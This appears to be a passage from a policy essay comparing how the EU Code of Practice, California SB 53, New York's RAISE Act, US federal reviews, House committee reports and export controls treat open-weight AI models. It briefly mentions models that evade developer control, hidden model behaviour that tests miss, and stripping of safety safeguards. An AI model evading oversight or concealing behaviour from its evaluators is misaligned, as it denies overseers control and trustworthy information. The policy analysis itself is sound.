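M rises whenever somebody releases a stronger open-weight model, and it almost never falls, because a release can't be undone. In Epoch AI's hacking scores, for example, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 160, while the closed models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored 157 and 162. If hacking were the only capability that mattered, GPT-5.4 would be exempt and GPT-5.5 would not. A new open-weight model that scored 165 would exempt GPT-5.5 too, even though GPT-5.5 itself had not changed.

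The reasoning behind the exemption is sensible as far as theft goes. A criminal gains little by stealing a model if a better one is available for free, and strong security is expensive, so it would be wasteful to guard the weaker model heavily.

Besides stealing a model, an intruder could secretly alter one that hospitals or banks rely on, and a better model elsewhere would not help them. The exemption covers all of Commitment 6, so it also removes the Code's protection against tampering. The AI Act still requires adequate cybersecurity, so a company would be unwise to treat the exemption as permission to neglect security.

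The word "capabilities" is also ambiguous, because a model can be worse than a downloadable model at hacking but better at biology. On a cautious reading, a model is exempt only if a single downloadable model is better than it in every ability relevant to systemic risk. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on the British hacking tests, but a tie isn't enough, so those results would not exempt Mythos 5.

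How the better model became available apparently makes no difference. If thieves stole a company's powerful closed model and put its weights online, those weights would be publicly available for download, and every weaker model could become exempt, including those of the company's competitors.

Commitment 5 has no similar exemption, so a closed developer can't drop its safeguards against misuse when a stronger open model appears. This limits the damage from the moving baseline. Security duties also end when the developer publishes or securely deletes the weights, which is unavoidable, since there is no point in securing weights that are already public.

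The Code also allows comparison with a "safe reference model". A developer can skip some of the regular updates to its risk report if it shows that its model is similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk. This comparison is better than the one in Commitment 6 because the older model has to be safe and not merely available, so a competitor's reckless release would not lower the standard.

### California and New York

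California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Their developers must publish information about them before deployment and report serious safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines deployment to include making a model available to others for modification or copying, so publishing the weights counts as deployment.

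California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. California therefore includes loss of control without asking whether openness makes it worse, as Tse and colleagues did.

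The law does contain a comparison about information. A risk doesn't count if it comes from information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". This is close to a pre-AI baseline and resembles the part of NTIA's second condition that compares models with search engines.

Suppose a model explains how to make a certain poison. The risk is outside the definition if the same explanation is in a library book, but inside it if the only other source is another company's open-weight model, because that model is also a foundation model. If ten developers released models that give the same explanation, none could cite the other nine to put its own model's risk outside the definition. But under Commitment 6, the release of one powerful open-weight model can exempt any number of weaker models from security duties.

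Neither rule can fairly be called simply stricter, because California's comparison determines whether a danger counts as catastrophic, while the Code's determines whether a developer must protect a model from intruders. But California's baseline is the better choice for a definition of risk, since AI companies can't change it by releasing more models. The law also has no exemption like the one in Commitment 6, so large developers must describe how they secure unreleased weights even if a better model is already public.

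The phrase "substantially similar form" probably keeps the exclusion narrow. Facts scattered across 30 scientific papers are not obviously similar to a clear set of instructions, and a beginner cannot get a diagnosis of a specific failed experiment from a library book. The exclusion also does not cover a model that carries out a cyberattack by itself, because the danger comes from the model's actions rather than from information it gives to a person.

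The baseline still includes some AI output. If someone posts a model's answer on an ordinary website, the public can then, on a literal reading, get it from a source other than a foundation model. The baseline will contain more of this output as AI-written text spreads. Fixing the baseline at a set date would solve this problem, but a regulator would then have to establish what was public on that date.

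The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had no similar exclusion. It barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. A developer was responsible for harm done by another person only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor and it could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the harm.

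The substantial-factor test matters when a criminal could have used any of several models. Courts have long used such tests in cases like that of the five asbestos mines. Under this test, a developer of open weights could not escape liability merely by showing that an equally dangerous model was available elsewhere.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law and emphasized publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents. The amendments also appear to have added California's exclusion for public information. If so, both states now use much the same pre-AI comparison.

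Sexual images, the harm that most clearly passed NTIA's test, fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk. The federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act applies equally to images from Grok and Stable Diffusion, so prosecutors don't have to compare open models with closed ones.

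### Federal support and the 2026 review

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 set no test that an open-weight release had to pass. It treated open weights mainly as an asset and left the decision to release them "fundamentally up to the developer". It assigned NTIA, which had written the conditions a year earlier, to bring people together to help small businesses adopt open models. The plan also called for leading open models "founded on American values", so the country of origin was already a concern.

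In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which created the voluntary review of powerful models. Officials were to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

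The order doesn't distinguish between open and closed models. A model qualifies based on its "advanced cyber capabilities", and no one has to show that it is more dangerous than competing models or that openness adds to the danger. The order also expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing for the "publication, release, or distribution" of models. If an open-weight model did badly in the review, the order would not stop its developer from publishing it.

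The framework that officials wrote under the order seems narrower, given the exemption for open-weight models that Dahlkamp and colleagues reported. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described the exemption as covering models made by US companies. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, also referred to American open-weight models and added that models exempt at first might face review later if their abilities improved sharply.

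These accounts leave it unclear whether the exemption covers Chinese models. MacCarthy thought it seemed to. The text could settle this, but it was still secret in October, when Conner listed which models it covers among the open questions.

If the reports are right, the framework treats openness in almost the opposite way to NTIA's test. NTIA asked whether open release adds enough danger to justify special attention, while under this framework open models get less attention however much danger their release adds. The best available justification is that open models are still weaker than the leading closed ones, so reviewing the closed ones covers the most dangerous abilities first. That is a good reason for a small staff to start with closed models, but a poor reason to exempt all open models.

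Xinhua's sources said that only closed models with the "most advanced" hacking abilities would go through the review. If officials judge "most advanced" against the current frontier, the standard will shift as the frontier advances. They could avoid this by setting a fixed level of ability, which the order's reference to a threshold would allow.

The exemption also leaves out the models for which thirty days of testing before release would be most valuable. Inviting open developers to take part in a voluntary review takes little effort, even if many might refuse, particularly those in China. Government testers managed to examine Kimi K3 in time.

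### Is the worry about openness or about China?

The House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models on 20 November 2026. Its 12 recommendations include building an American open-weight alternative, evaluating Chinese models systematically, and barring them from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

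Most of the chairmen's argument is about the models' origin. They compare the models with Huawei's telecoms equipment. Small carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen fear that American companies will come to depend on developers who "answer to Beijing", and that these models may behave in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), which opened the inquiry in April, also covered Chinese models that customers reach through an API. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), a press release, lists the models' origin, data and training among the main subjects.

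Other parts of the argument do concern openness. The chairmen warn that anyone can strip the safeguards from the newest model by Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) with a few thousand dollars of computing. They also describe breaches at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

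Changing one fact at a time can separate the dangers of openness from those of origin. If an American company had published the same weights as Zhipu, a criminal could still remove the safeguards, so that danger comes from openness. American customers' dependence on a Chinese company comes from origin, because it would remain if Zhipu had kept its weights and sold access from China. Openness reduces some harms, since a company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers need not send its data to China, as it might if it used an API.

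Openness also makes a model's origin harder to trace. The chairmen point out that a developer can download a model, adapt and rename it, and put it into other products without disclosing where it came from. A company might then use a Chinese model without knowing it. This is a real difference between open and closed models. The report also recommends keeping a record of the models inside each product, which suits this problem well.

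The proposed contracting ban mainly addresses where a model comes from. It would protect federal work from hidden behaviour and from dependence on Chinese suppliers. It would not stop an attacker from using a Chinese model against a Korean bank, since the attacker isn't a federal contractor. The evidence about stripped safeguards is therefore a weak argument for the ban, though it may be a good argument for better cyber defence.

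NTIA's difference condition would keep these issues apart because it compares open models with closed ones and does not include nationality. A fair test of openness would compare open and closed models from the same country, whether China or the United States. Comparing a Chinese open model with an American closed one can't show whether a difference comes from openness or nationality.

Other proposals in Congress are more plainly based on a model's origin. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill described by MeriTalk, would bar federal agencies from buying or using models from companies tied to the Chinese Communist Party or other foreign adversaries unless they get special approval. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) covers a September bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, so its sponsors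 evidently don't regard openness itself as the problem.

Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, attributes the concern about dependence to a business model in which Chinese companies can give away the weights and earn money from the products and services around them, as Huawei did with telecoms. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, would put Chinese models through the same compulsory safety tests as all others. That seems right for dangers such as help with weapons, which don't depend on the developer's nationality. Safety tests are less suited to the concern about dependence, because users can come to depend on a foreign supplier even if its model is safe.

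### Which controls could reach weights already released?

Export controls on AI models have so far applied to closed developers. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, notes that the control did not cover open-weight models. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, nearly the same comparison as in Commitment 6. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

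In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further, sending Anthropic a letter that required it to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The department later allowed access for certain trusted partners.

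No developer could have obeyed such an order for weights that were already public. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* says open-weight models have avoided the licence requirement because nobody can practically contain them after publication. That reasoning follows NTIA's principle that a risk should count only if policy could affect it. But it justifies exempting only models that have already been released, not those that a developer is about to release.

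Khawam's view is that export controls can still work on open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. The main proposals act at very different points:

| Measure | Future models | Weights already released |
|---|---|---|
| US licence to publish weights | Could delay or stop an American release | No effect on existing copies |
| Adding a Chinese developer to the Entity List | Could slow its next model by limiting American supplies | No effect on existing copies |
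| Chinese limits on exporting weights | Could keep new Chinese models at home | No effect on copies already abroad |
| Duties on American websites and cloud companies | Could limit distribution in the United States | Would make large models harder to get and run, but leave private copies |
| Federal contracting ban | Would keep the models out of covered work | Would work if contractors know which models they use |

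The Entity List names foreign organisations to which American companies may not supply certain goods without a licence. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) said the administration would probably add some Chinese technology companies to the list, and reported that Beijing was considering its own export restrictions. But being listed doesn't prevent a company from publishing a model. Zhipu was already on the list when it released GLM-5.3, the model whose hacking ability worried the House chairmen.

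A compulsory licence would be stronger, but only before a model is published and only for developers within reach of US law. An article in Just Security objects that export controls on open models would do little about misuse inside the United States and would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy the open access that makes these models useful. The objection about open access is correct, but a government that had found a model too dangerous to publish would presumably accept that loss. The objection is much more persuasive against controls on every open model.

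The US Constitution may also limit licensing. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. The usual American protections against censorship by licence include clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court. A short, expiring pause on publication would fit these protections better than an indefinite ban would.

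Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Once weights are released, a ban can forbid companies to host them, rent out computers to run them, or use them in products, but it can't make the file disappear. This is much the same as the ban MacCarthy proposes for models that fail their safety tests, and it has the same limits.

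The contracting ban is the most likely to work as intended because it regulates the model's user rather than the file. A contractor can stop using a model even though its weights remain online, and the government can check compliance. But the model is hard to find, especially if a supplier has renamed it, so the House report's recommendation to list the models inside each product would have to be carried out first.
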